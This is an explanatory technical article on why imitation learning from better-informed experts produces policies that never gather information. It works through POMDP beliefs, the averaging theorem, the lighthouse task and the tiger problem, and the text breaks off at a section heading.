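# Why imitating a better-informed expert yields policies that never gather information

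## Experts who can see more than their imitators

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by having it copy an expert, which may be a person or another program. The expert often has information that the machine will lack once it works alone. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns fruit picking from human pickers. People judge ripeness by sight and touch, and may leave a fruit that looks ripe but feels too hard. The robot has cameras but no sense of touch, so if it picks everything that looks ripe from one side, it may bring in a lot of underripe fruit. It would do better to turn a borderline fruit around on the branch and look at the rest of it. The human pickers never do this because they can feel the fruit, so the demonstrations contain no example for the robot to copy.

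The human pickers gather information with their fingers, so their demonstrations don't show a robot with cameras how to gather it. The same problem can arise wherever an expert sees more than its imitator. The imitator needs to look, probe or wait before it acts, but it has learned from an expert that didn't need to. Most of the vocabulary for explaining this comes from the theory of decisions under uncertainty.

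### States, observations and beliefs

The *state* of the world is everything about the situation that affects what happens next and how well it goes. When an agent, such as the robot, takes an action, the state changes and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the step was. A ripe fruit in the basket might bring +1 and an underripe one −1. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole task, usually with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a random policy gives each action a probability.

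In the simplest models, the agent always knows the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought to artificial intelligence a harder model from operations research, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the agent receives only an *observation*, such as a camera image, whose probability depends on the state. A POMDP consists of the possible states, actions and observations, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation, and the rewards. The *hidden state* is the part of the situation that the expert sees and the imitator does not. In the orchard, it is the firmness of each fruit.

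Because a single observation often fits several states, the agent needs memory. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) gives a small example with two states that look identical. The agent earns r whenever it jumps to the other state and loses r whenever it stays put, but the action that makes it jump differs between the two. Take r = 1 and γ = 0.9. An agent that sees the state jumps every time and earns a return of 10. If the agent can't see the state and has no memory, always taking the same action earns −8 at best, because it jumps once and then stays put. Flipping a coin averages 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two actions, which earns at least 8 even if its first guess is wrong. The *history* is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and in this example it makes up for most of what the agent loses by not seeing the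 state.

A history can grow without limit, but the agent can summarize what it implies about the state as a list of probabilities, called the *posterior* or *belief*, and update the list by Bayes' rule. Suppose that half of all borderline fruit are ripe, and that a look at the far side is right 80% of the time, the accuracy of a sensor in Spaan's chapter. The robot turns a borderline fruit and the far side looks ripe. Of all borderline fruit, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 are ripe and look ripe, while 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 are unripe but look ripe. The probability that this one is ripe is therefore 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8. If the robot looks again, with errors independent of the first look, the probability rises to about 0.94 if the fruit looks ripe and returns to 0.5 if it looks unripe.

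A robot can also learn from failing to find something. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a row of four cells with a goal in the third. A robot starts in the first, second or fourth cell with equal probability, and its moves go the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way otherwise. It moves east and does not see the goal, so the probabilities for those three cells become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. From these failed attempts alone, the robot can infer that it is probably stuck against the far wall.

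If the agent computes its belief correctly from a correct model of the world, remembering more about the past would not help it, so it can do as well as possible with a rule that maps beliefs to actions. The *Bayes-optimal policy* has the highest expected return among policies that use only the imitator's history. It is the right standard for an imitator because it uses only information the imitator has.

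A Bayes-optimal policy will often include *information-gathering actions*, which are worth taking only for what they reveal. A robot unsure of its location in an office building may do well to read the signs on the wall or look for a landmark first. Kaelbling and colleagues add that the theory doesn't treat such actions as a separate class, since nearly every action both changes the world and gives the agent information. A robot that crashes at a dead end learns where it is from the crash. Some actions, such as turning a fruit to see its far side, are still clear cases of information gathering, and these matter most for imitation.

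### Copying an expert

Imitation is attractive in practice because people can demonstrate tasks they could not program, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. In *behaviour cloning*, the most direct method, engineers record what the expert did in many situations and train a model to predict the expert's action from the imitator's observation. This is ordinary supervised learning, which is also used to train programs to label photographs. An early success was ALVINN, a 1988 neural network with one hidden layer of five units, which learned to steer a vehicle from images and drove across North America.

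Cloning has a well-known weakness even when the imitator sees everything the expert sees. The imitator learns only from situations the expert reached, so a mistake may take it somewhere it has no examples for, where it makes more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the expected number of mistakes over T steps can be up to T²ε, where ε is the imitator's error rate in situations the expert reaches. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, that is up to 25 expected mistakes, compared with 0.5 if mistakes never led to further mistakes.

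Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is the standard algorithm for *interactive imitation*. It starts like cloning, with a policy trained on the expert's demonstrations. Then the learner acts, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner retrains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, expected mistakes grow roughly in proportion to T instead of T².

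DAgger changes which situations get labels, but the labels still come from the same expert. An expert who can feel the fruit will label each one "pick" or "leave" according to its firmness and will never label one "turn it around", no matter how many borderline fruit the robot encounters.

### Why engineers choose privileged experts

A *privileged expert* is a demonstrator or teacher that uses the hidden state to choose actions. The orchard demonstrator has this advantage incidentally, through having human hands, but in much current work engineers provide it deliberately and for good reasons.

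Extra information makes a good expert easy to build. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, note that the experts in navigation tasks are often shortest-path algorithms with access to the full map. Such a planner can give consistent labels at every step. A learner trained on these labels depends much less on finding success by chance, which matters when reward comes only at the end of a long task.

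Simulators are another source of privileged information. Physical robots are slow and expensive, and they can damage themselves while they practise. A physics simulator avoids these problems and also holds the exact state of every object in the scene, which *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) notes is often infeasible to obtain in the real world. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers use this information. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error for reward, is much easier when the input is a short list of numbers that describes the state completely than when it is a stream of images. Engineers therefore train an expert on the numbers first, then train a second policy to copy it from images. The two stages together can need fewer trials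 than reinforcement learning from images alone.

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) calls this two-stage recipe a common strategy and illustrates its drawback with a small grid of obstacles. The teacher sees all the cells around it and walks to the goal without changing the direction it faces. The student sees only the three cells in front of it and has to turn to find its way. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a household robot that searches for an object. A planner with the full map of the training homes can show the robot how to fetch the object once its location is known, but not how to search for it.

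A better-informed teacher can make this problem worse. According to *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), a teacher with more information learns faster and performs better, but it may come to rely on facts the student cannot infer. Language models now learn this way too. Only the teacher's prompt includes the privileged information, which may be a worked solution or the correct answer, as in *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026).

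### The imitation gap

Hidden information does no harm when the expert ignores it. If the human pickers went by colour alone, their sense of touch would make no difference to what the robot learned. According to Mammadov and colleagues, the problem arises when two states look the same to the imitator but the expert acts differently in them. The imitator has to respond to both in the same way, so it cannot match the expert in both. If such pairs occur with any probability, some error remains even after perfect training. The same is true for an imitator with memory when the two states have the same history.

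Weihs and colleagues coined the term *imitation gap* for the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy the student ends up with. Vuorio and colleagues use it for the cause of that difference, the mismatch between what the teacher and the student can observe. Below, the term means the difference between the expert's policy and the best copy the imitator can learn, along with the resulting loss of reward.

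Other authors use "imitation gap" more broadly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, define it as J(expert) − J(learner), where J is expected return. In their setting, the learner could in principle reproduce the expert exactly, and the shortfall comes from imperfect training. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses the broader sense and treats information seen only by the expert as only one cause of the gap. If the learner's history already contains that information, the paper's bound on the gap reduces to the usual T²ε growth.

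Even in the narrower sense, it would be wrong to blame imitation for the whole loss of reward, because an imitator that behaved perfectly would usually still earn less than an expert that sees everything. The loss splits into two parts:

J(expert) − J(copy) = [J(expert) − J(Bayes-optimal)] + [J(Bayes-optimal) − J(copy)]

The first bracket is the loss from not seeing the hidden state. In the fruit-picking example, it includes the time the robot spends turning fruit and the occasional mistakes it makes even after looking carefully. No training method can remove this loss with the robot's current sensors. The second bracket is the avoidable loss from copying the pickers instead of using a better policy available to the robot.

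### Where the idea came from

The underlying problem predates its name. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, studied robot navigation under partial observability. One method they examined, later known as QMDP, is a shortcut that averages a fully informed agent's action values over the belief about the current state. Warrington and colleagues trace one of their test problems, a grid where the agent can press a button to reveal what it cannot see, to that paper. In imitation learning, Pinto and colleagues used DAgger to train a policy that saw only images to copy an expert that saw the simulator's full state. The copy improved quickly but levelled off at a lower performance than their own method. They suggested, in one sentence, that cloning would fail if the expert depended on something in the full state that the images did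 not show. In 2020, Weihs and colleagues in July and Warrington and colleagues in December each proved that the ideal copy averages the expert's behaviour over the situations the imitator cannot tell apart.

The imitator does not learn to turn fruit, although the robot's arm can do it and doing it would raise the robot's return. To see why, we need to look at what the training objective rewards when the expert's choice depends on something the imitator cannot see. More data would not help, since another thousand hours of human picking would contain no more turned fruit than the first thousand. A larger network would only predict the same picks more accurately.

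## Why the imitator ends up averaging the expert's actions

Suppose the fruit-picking robot's training data contain 1,000 borderline fruit that look the same to its camera. Half of them were ripe, so the human pickers took 500 and left 500. The network gets the same input each time, so it has to output the same probabilities for the possible actions each time. With the usual training loss, the best probabilities are 50% "pick", 50% "leave" and 0% "turn the fruit around".

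### The averaging theorem

The usual loss is the *cross-entropy*. For each training example it equals −log π(a|o), where a is the expert's action, o is the imitator's observation, and π(a|o) is the probability the imitator gave to that action. The loss is zero if this probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

On the borderline fruit, an imitator that picks half the time and leaves half the time has an average loss of 0.693, using natural logarithms. One that picks 80% of the time and leaves 20% has an average loss of 0.916, because it gives a low probability to leaving, which is what the pickers did with 500 of the fruit. One that turns the fruit 10% of the time and splits the rest evenly between picking and leaving has an average loss of 0.799. The pickers never turned a fruit, so any probability placed on turning raises the loss, and training drives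 it to zero.

Weihs and colleagues, in their Proposition 1, and Warrington and colleagues, in their Theorem 1, proved the general result. Write s for the state, including its hidden part, and π_E(a|s) for the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. Write p(s|o) for the posterior probability of state s. If the imitator has a memory, o stands for its whole history. The imitator with the lowest expected cross-entropy is then the *averaged policy*:

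π(a|o) = Σ_s p(s|o) π_E(a|s)

The proof is short. Start with the expected loss over all training situations:

L(π) = Σ_o p(o) Σ_s p(s|o) [ −Σ_a π_E(a|s) log π(a|o) ]

This sorts the examples first by what the imitator saw and then by the state behind it. The imitator doesn't see s, so log π(a|o) is the same number for every state that fits the observation. It can therefore come outside the sum over states:

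L(π) = Σ_o p(o) [ −Σ_a ( Σ_s p(s|o) π_E(a|s) ) log π(a|o) ]

The expression in round brackets is the averaged policy, π̄(a|o). The expert affects the loss only through this average, so two experts who behave differently but have the same average would produce the same imitator.

It remains to choose π(·|o), for each observation, so that −Σ_a π̄(a|o) log π(a|o) is as small as possible. Gibbs' inequality gives the answer, π = π̄. It follows from the fact that log x is never more than x − 1:

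Σ_a π̄ log(π/π̄) ≤ Σ_a π̄ (π/π̄ − 1) ≤ 0

So −Σ π̄ log π is never less than −Σ π̄ log π̄, with equality only when π = π̄. If the imitator can represent any mapping from observations to probabilities, as both papers assume, then minimising the loss separately for each observation also minimises the total.

Warrington and colleagues state the theorem with a different loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from expert to imitator, KL(π_E‖π) = Σ_a π_E log(π_E/π). This is the cross-entropy minus the expert's own entropy, which training the imitator can't change, so the same policy minimizes both. They also point out that sampling several states from the posterior for one history is usually impractical, because it would mean rerunning the task until the same history came up again. Training needs only individual pairs of a history and the state behind it, because fitting the imitator to the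 conflicting labels averages them.

### The loss that remains

Even the best imitator has some loss left over. Putting the averaged policy into the expected KL divergence gives

Σ_o p(o) Σ_s p(s|o) Σ_a π_E(a|s) log [ π_E(a|s) / π̄(a|o) ] = I(A; S | O)

The right-hand side is the *conditional mutual information* between the expert's action and the state, given the observation. It measures how much better someone who has the observation could predict the expert's action if they also learned the state. The two sides are equal by definition, since π_E(a|s) is the probability of the action given both the state and the observation, and π̄(a|o) is its probability given the observation alone. If the expert never acts at random, the leftover loss is the entropy of the averaged policy. For a borderline fruit this is log 2, or one bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question that the pickers can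 settle by touch but not from the camera image. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove the same theorem in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* for a language model that learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) calls the leftover loss in that setting an irreducible lower bound.

More data only gives the imitator a better estimate of the average. The observed share of "pick" labels typically falls within about 5 percentage points of the true 50% with 100 borderline fruit, and within about half a point with 10,000. A larger network may push the loss on its training examples below log 2 by memorising individual fruit, but this won't help with fruit it hasn't seen before.

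A robotics paper separates the part of the loss that training can remove from the part that it can't. In the method of He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Self-Distillation*, the teacher sees the current camera images and also later frames from the same demonstration, which show what happened next. The student sees only the current images and compresses them into a short summary before choosing its actions. Let F be the later frames, C everything the student could use now (images, the robot's own position and the instruction), and G what is left of C after the compression. For fixed network weights, the expected KL divergence from teacher to student is

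I(A; F | C) + I(A; C | G) + E[ KL( averaged teacher given G ‖ student ) ]

The last term is ordinary approximation error, which more data and longer training can shrink. The middle term is information in the images that the student's summary lost, so a better summary could recover it. The first term depends only on the teacher and on what the robot can observe. If ripe fruit had a slightly different sheen that the fruit picker's network had been missing, a larger network might detect it. But the posterior in the theorem already uses everything in the image, and it is still 50–50 for the borderline fruit.

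The leftover loss is a poor guide to how much reward the imitator loses. Suppose a picker drops fruit into the left or the right basket for a hidden reason that doesn't affect the reward. The leftover loss is log 2, but the imitator loses no reward by choosing at random. Now suppose a hidden fault is present 1% of the time and the expert then does something different. The leftover loss is only 0.056, but if ignoring the fault wrecks the robot, the imitator will wreck it in nearly 1% of runs. Warrington and colleagues accordingly guarantee good performance only when the divergence is exactly zero, and warn that with any positive divergence, however small, the reward may be arbitrarily low.

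### Which posterior the imitator learns

The posterior in the theorem comes from the training situations, so it depends on who generated them. If the pickers worked mostly on the sunny side of the trees, where 80% of borderline fruit are ripe, the robot will learn to pick borderline fruit 80% of the time. It will do the same on the shady side if the two sides look the same in its camera images. The averaged policy uses the right probabilities only if the mix of situations is the same in training and in use.

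In an example from *PAST* (2026), a student must write a string of T identical bits. If it tosses a fair coin for each bit, it succeeds with probability 2/2ᵀ, or about 0.2% when T = 10. The teacher knows a hidden bit and always succeeds by writing it in every position. In training, the teacher labels every position of a string the student has written with the hidden bit, which is the last bit of that string. The earlier bits don't reveal the last one, so given those bits, each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The averaged policy is therefore to toss a fair coin, which the student already does, so training on a perfect teacher changes nothing and leaves a loss of log 2 at every position.

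The outcome would be different if the student learned from strings that the teacher had written, even with the same teacher and hidden bit. The first label would still be a coin toss, but every later label would match the bits before it. The student would learn to repeat its first bit, and it would succeed every time.

In interactive imitation the learner generates the situations, so the posterior in the theorem can depend on the imitator's policy, which itself depends on the posterior. This circularity disappears if the imitator remembers everything. The imitator chose its past actions without seeing the hidden state, so the probabilities with which it chose them cancel out of Bayes' rule. The posterior is then the ordinary belief described earlier, whatever policy produced the history.

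With a shorter memory, the expert's average does depend on the policy being trained, so training has to reach a *fixed point*, a policy that equals the expert's average over the situations that this same policy produces. Warrington and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of acting and retraining converge to one, assuming a flexible enough network and exact minimisation in each round. Their proof starts at the first step, where the situations don't depend on the policy, so the first round gets the first action right. This settles which situations arise at the second step, so the second round gets the second action right, and so on. After k rounds, any remaining error lies beyond the first k steps, where discounting shrinks it roughly in proportion to γᵏ. They report that the procedure also converges in practice when the updates are inexact.

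The argument is simplest when the history shows how many steps have passed, but a calculation with Spaan's example of two identical-looking states gives the same rate for an imitator with no memory. Action A makes the agent jump from state 1, and action B makes it jump from state 2. Each step is weighted by its discount, again with γ = 0.9, and the first imitator always chooses A. It soon gets stuck in state 2, where the expert's label is B, so 95% of the labels are B. The retrained imitator chooses B 95% of the time and spends most of its time stuck in state 1, where the label is A, so 90.5% of the next labels are A. With each round, the imitator's probability of choosing A crosses 50% and ends 10% closer to it, until the imitator chooses each action half the time. At that point it spends half its time in each state, the labels split evenly, and retraining has no further effect. DAgger gets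 there faster because it keeps the old examples, and the labels from the first two rounds together are already 48% A.

With interactive training, this imitator learns the correct average of the expert's actions, which is a coin toss. The policy is still poor because a coin toss earns an average reward of zero in this task.

### How the loss function changes the average

An imitator trained with cross-entropy learns a mixture of the expert's actions and samples one each time it acts. Other losses combine the expert's actions differently.

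When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, engineers often train with squared error. Suppose a driver has to go round a pillar and turns 20° left or 20° right, depending on which aisle is blocked further on. The imitator can't see the blockage, and each side is blocked half the time. If the imitator always steers at angle m, its expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(a − m)²] = Var(a) + (E[a] − m)²

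The first part is the variance of the driver's angles, 400 squared degrees, and it plays the same role as mutual information did earlier. The second part is zero when m equals the mean of the driver's angles, which is 0°. The imitator therefore drives straight into the pillar, which the driver never did.

Changing the loss won't always prevent averaging. If the network can only produce a single bell curve over steering angles, cross-entropy will also centre the curve on 0°, because the network can't represent a mixture of left and right. But some policies trained with squared error do reproduce a mixture. He and colleagues' robot builds each action from random noise in a series of small steps, and its squared error applies to the direction of each step. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, so the robot can go left on one run and right on the next.

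A third choice is *reverse KL*, KL(π‖π_E), which swaps the two policies and heavily penalises the imitator for actions that the expert almost never takes. One of the methods in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses it between a student and a privileged teacher. Reverse KL is usually described as favouring one mode, meaning one peak of a distribution that has several. This is true if the imitator tries to match the averaged policy and can produce only a single bell curve, which would settle on left or right and miss the pillar.

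A privileged expert, however, usually provides a separate target for each hidden state. A short calculation shows what minimising the average reverse KL to these targets does. For a given observation, the loss is

Σ_a π(a|o) [ log π(a|o) − Σ_s p(s|o) log π_E(a|s) ]

and by Gibbs' inequality again, it is smallest when π(a|o) is proportional to Π_s π_E(a|s)^p(s|o). This is a weighted geometric mean of the expert's probabilities, where cross-entropy gives the ordinary weighted mean. It leans further towards the likelier state. Suppose a fruit is ripe with probability 0.8 and the pickers do the right thing 99% of the time. Cross-entropy gives a copy that picks the fruit 79% of the time, and reverse KL gives one that picks it 94% of the time. At even odds neither action gains an advantage. If the driver's angles form two equally wide bell curves around −20° and +20°, their geometric mean is a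 bell curve around 0°, and the car hits the pillar again.

The geometric mean can also favour an action that the expert rarely takes in any state. Suppose the pickers turn 1 fruit in 100 at random and make a mistake, such as leaving a ripe fruit, only once in 100,000. On a 50–50 fruit, the reverse-KL copy would turn the fruit 61% of the time, and the cross-entropy copy 1% of the time. The reverse-KL copy would scratch the bark just as often if the pickers did that 1% of the time instead, so the turning only looks like information gathering. The loss favours actions that aren't extremely rare for the expert in any of the possible states, whether or not they reveal anything. If the expert never acts at random, every action may have zero probability in at least one of those states, and the loss is then infinite whatever the imitator does.

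### The lighthouse task

Weihs and colleagues use a small search task they call the lighthouse to show what averaging does over a whole episode. An agent starts at position 0 on a line of cells from −N to N. The goal is equally likely to be at either end. The agent sees i cells in each direction and remembers everything it has seen and done. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight there in N steps.

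The best policy for the agent is to pick a direction and walk until the end of the line comes into view, which takes N − i steps. If the goal is there, the agent continues to it, for a total of N steps. If not, it walks back past its starting point to the other end, for a total of 3N − 2i steps. The average is 2N − i steps.

Until the agent sees an end of the line, both goal positions remain equally likely, so the teacher's label is "left" half the time and "right" half the time. The averaged policy therefore moves left or right with probability 0.5 each at every step. Once the agent sees an end, it knows where the goal is and goes straight there. Weihs and colleagues derive this policy in their appendix for training situations drawn uniformly from all possible states, so the agent's past moves carry no information about the goal, whereas the teacher's moves would.

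The paper gives no step counts for this task, but we can calculate them from the policy. A random walk takes m² steps on average to get m cells away from its starting point, so the copy needs (N − i)² steps on average to see an end. The goal is then equally likely to be i or 2N − i cells away, which averages N, so the total is (N − i)² + N. For N = 10 and i = 1, the copy takes 91 steps on average, the best policy 19 and the teacher 10. Of the copy's 81 extra steps, 9 come from not seeing the goal and 72 from copying the teacher. On a line ten times as long, with the same sight, the copy needs 9,901 steps and the best policy 199. The gap shrinks as sight improves. With N = 10, the copy takes 35 steps and the best policy 15 when i = 5, and both take 11 when i = 9.

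The best policy here uses only left and right steps, and the teacher takes both all the time, so the copy isn't missing any action. The copy does eventually find an end of the line, but only by wandering close enough to see it.

The same method shows what happens when the teacher also has limited sight, j cells, and has to search for itself. Suppose it always tries the right-hand end first. The copy follows it to the right for N − j steps, at which point the teacher sees the end and the copy doesn't. From then on the labels split evenly, and the copy wanders until an end comes into its own view. The expected total is (N − j) + (N − i)² − (N − j)² + N. For N = 10 and a copy that sees one cell:

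| Teacher's sight (cells) | Teacher's average steps | Copy's average steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 18 | 35 |
| 3 | 17 | 49 |
| 5 | 15 | 71 |
| 7 | 13 | 85 |
| 10 | 10 | 91 |

When the expert and the imitator can see equally far, the imitator learns the expert's search behavior perfectly. An expert that sees one cell further does the task slightly better, but its imitator takes nearly twice as long.

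### The lighthouse in two dimensions

Weihs and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch on a square grid with the goal in one of the four corners. The imitator sees the square of cells within i of its position and also receives its previous action as input. The expert follows the optimal policy for an agent that sees the cells within j. They used odd values of i and j up to 15, with j at least as large as i. For each pair, they trained 25 imitators, tested each on 200 random episodes of at most 1,000 steps, and recorded the average number of steps.

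Two choices in the set-up make it a fair test of the theorem. The imitator's network was a single linear layer, but the researchers encoded its observations so that the network could represent any policy based on them. They also tuned the learning rate to favour imitation, trying 100 values for every pair with a mismatch and selecting those that gave the lowest cross-entropy. They call the training method behaviour cloning, but in the terms used here it was interactive imitation, because the expert labelled situations generated by the imitator's own moves.

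When the imitator and the teacher had the same sight, the imitator came close to the best possible average. Even a small increase in the teacher's sight made the imitator dramatically worse. The results don't match the theory perfectly even at equal sight, where the theorem predicts no leftover loss. In a separate count after 300,000 training steps, all 25 runs came within 5% of the optimum at sights of 1 and 15, but only 52% did at a sight of 5. Ordinary training difficulty therefore probably causes some of the shortfall in the mismatched pairs, but it can't explain why performance drops so sharply as soon as the teacher sees further.

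Performance tended to fall as the teacher's sight increased, but not steadily, and the pairs with the largest mismatch weren't always the worst. Weihs and colleagues attribute this to the mix of training situations, which their theory holds fixed but which shifted in the experiment as the imitator learned. They say this shift leads to complex learning dynamics. The one-dimensional calculation suggests a further reason. Most of the increase in the copy's average steps comes from the teacher's first few cells of extra sight, and the average rises only from 85 to 91 steps as the teacher's sight goes from 7 cells to 10. If the two-dimensional task levels off in the same way, small differences in training could easily change which of two far-sighted teachers produces the worse copy.

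## Why a fully informed expert never looks, probes or waits

The fruit-picking robot is worse off than the copy in the lighthouse task, which had every action it needed but used them badly. The robot never learns the one action that would help. The same would happen in medicine. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes a doctor whose patient has complaints that fit several diseases. The doctor can wait and see, order tests, or go straight to a treatment such as surgery. A doctor who knew the disease from the start would have nothing to test for, and a trainee who studied that doctor's case records would find treatments but no tests. A test has value only to a person whose choice it might change, and decision theory gives a formula for that value.

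### What a look is worth

Howard (1966, reprinted 1983), in *Information Value Theory*, asked how much a decision maker should pay a perfect clairvoyant. Let U(a,s) be the expected reward of action a in state s, and p(s) the agent's probability for that state. An agent that has to choose now can expect

V_now = max_a Σ_s p(s) U(a,s)

If the clairvoyant reveals the state first, the agent can pick the best action for each state separately:

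V_perfect = Σ_s p(s) max_a U(a,s)

The *value of perfect information* is V_perfect − V_now. Most ways of looking are less reliable than a clairvoyant. If a look gives result o with probability p(o), the agent updates its belief and then chooses, which gives

V_look = Σ_o p(o) max_a Σ_s p(s|o) U(a,s)

The *value of imperfect information* is V_look − V_now. It can never exceed the value of perfect information, which Howard therefore used as an upper limit on what any experiment is worth.

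In the orchard, with the earlier rewards of +1 for a ripe fruit and −1 for an unripe one, picking a borderline fruit has an expected reward of 0, the same as leaving it. Knowing for certain which fruit are ripe would raise this to 0.5, because the robot would pick only the ripe half. Looking at the far side, which gives the right answer 80% of the time, raises it to 0.3, because half the fruit look ripe from behind and picking each of those has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The robot should turn a borderline fruit if the penalty for turning is less than 0.3. If 90% of the fruit were ripe, the same look would not increase the expected reward, because a fruit that looked unripe from behind would still be ripe with probability 0.69 and the robot would pick it anyway.

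The value of information therefore depends on what the agent can do with it, and only loosely on how uncertain the agent is. In Howard's main example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest rival bid. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the rival bid anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost would add 1/96 to that profit. Knowing the rival bid, whose range is only twice as wide, would add 27/96, because the company could then decide whether to win the contract.

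Information is never worth less than nothing to an agent that can ignore it. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out along with earlier versions by Frank Ramsey and Hosiasson. Write f(a,o) = Σ_s p(s) p(o|s) U(a,s). By Bayes' rule, the two quantities to compare are

V_look = Σ_o max_a f(a,o) and V_now = max_a Σ_o f(a,o)

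In V_look, the agent chooses an action for each result. It could choose the same action every time and get V_now, so V_look can't be lower than V_now. V_look is higher if there is any chance of a result that changes the agent's best action.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, lays out the proof's assumptions. The agent must expect to update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. Looking must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. A robot that tested fruit by squeezing it could similarly damage the fruit. The proof also assumes that looking loses no reward, so any loss must be subtracted from the value of the information. For people who care about risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the gain in expected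 utility from the highest price worth paying for the information. The two are equal for an agent that simply maximises expected reward.

### An expert with nothing to find out

An expert that sees the state assigns it probability 1. No result can change that belief, so V_now, V_look and V_perfect are all equal and the value of looking is zero. If looking carries a penalty c, the expert does worse by c when it looks.

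In a task with many steps, a look also takes time. Let V(s) be the expert's expected return from state s when it acts as well as possible. If a look changes nothing in the world, then looking first and acting afterwards brings −c + γV(s), which is less than V(s) whenever

c + (1 − γ)V(s) > 0

When a positive return lies ahead, any penalty for looking, however small, makes it strictly worse for the expert than not looking. The same is true of waiting if its only effect is to make something visible.

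The condition can fail when the expert faces a loss it can't avoid. Suppose an expert with γ = 0.95 had to choose between options that each carry a penalty of 100. It would rather take a penalty of 1 per step to keep "looking" forever, for a discounted total of 20. Its demonstrations would contain many looks, but the expert would be stalling, and a policy that imitated it would learn to stall too.

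Apart from such cases, the averaging theorem implies that the imitator never looks either. If the expert never looks in any state that the imitator thinks possible, the average is zero whatever the posterior. In the orchard, the value of a look falls from 0.3 to zero as the share of ripe fruit rises from 50% to 90%, but the imitator doesn't look in either case.

"Never" describes the policy with the lowest possible loss, on histories that occur in training. A real network usually gives every action some small probability, so a cloned robot could still turn a fruit by accident. Because recorded demonstrations never include a look, the robot would have had no training in what to do next.

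### The tiger and the treasure

Vuorio and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a version of a problem from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands in front of two doors. One hides gold worth +10 and the other a tiger worth −100, and each arrangement is equally likely. The agent can open a door, which ends the task, or listen for the tiger, which gives a reward of −1. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it always opens the other door without listening and earns 10.

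Suppose listening always reveals the safe door and there is no discounting. The copy has seen experts open each door half the time, so it opens one at random and averages (10 − 100)/2 = −45. An agent that listens once and then opens the safe door earns 9. The expert earns 10, which is 55 points more than the copy. One of those points is unavoidably lost by an agent that has to listen to find the safe door, and the other 54 are lost because of copying.

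In the original problem, the agent hears the tiger on the correct side only 85% of the time. The penalty for opening the tiger's door is ten times the reward for finding the gold, so opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the odds that it is safe are better than 10 to 1. Each time the agent hears the tiger on one side, the odds that the other door is safe are multiplied by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A sound from the opposite side cancels one such increase. After one sound, the odds are 5.7 to 1 and opening the other door has an expected reward of −6.5. After two sounds from the same side, the odds are 32 to 1 and the expected reward is +6.7.

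So two agreeing signals are enough to make opening worthwhile, but the agent does even better if it waits for more. The table shows calculated results for agents that listen until they have heard the tiger a set number of times more on one side than on the other.

| Lead at which the agent opens | Chance the door is safe | Expected reward from opening | Average number of listens | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
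| 1 | 85.0% | −6.5 | 1.0 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

A lead of three is best. Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two was best, but in their version the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game goes on, so extra listening delays the next prize. Even without discounting, an agent in the repeated game earns about 1.08 per step if it opens at a lead of two and about 0.98 if it waits for a lead of three, counting the step on which it opens. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut hearing accuracy to 65%, the agent needed a lead of five.

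The copy earns −45 however accurate its hearing is. With 85% accuracy, 4.8 points of its 55-point shortfall against the expert come from not seeing the tiger, and the other 50.2 come from copying the expert.

### Where "never" stops holding

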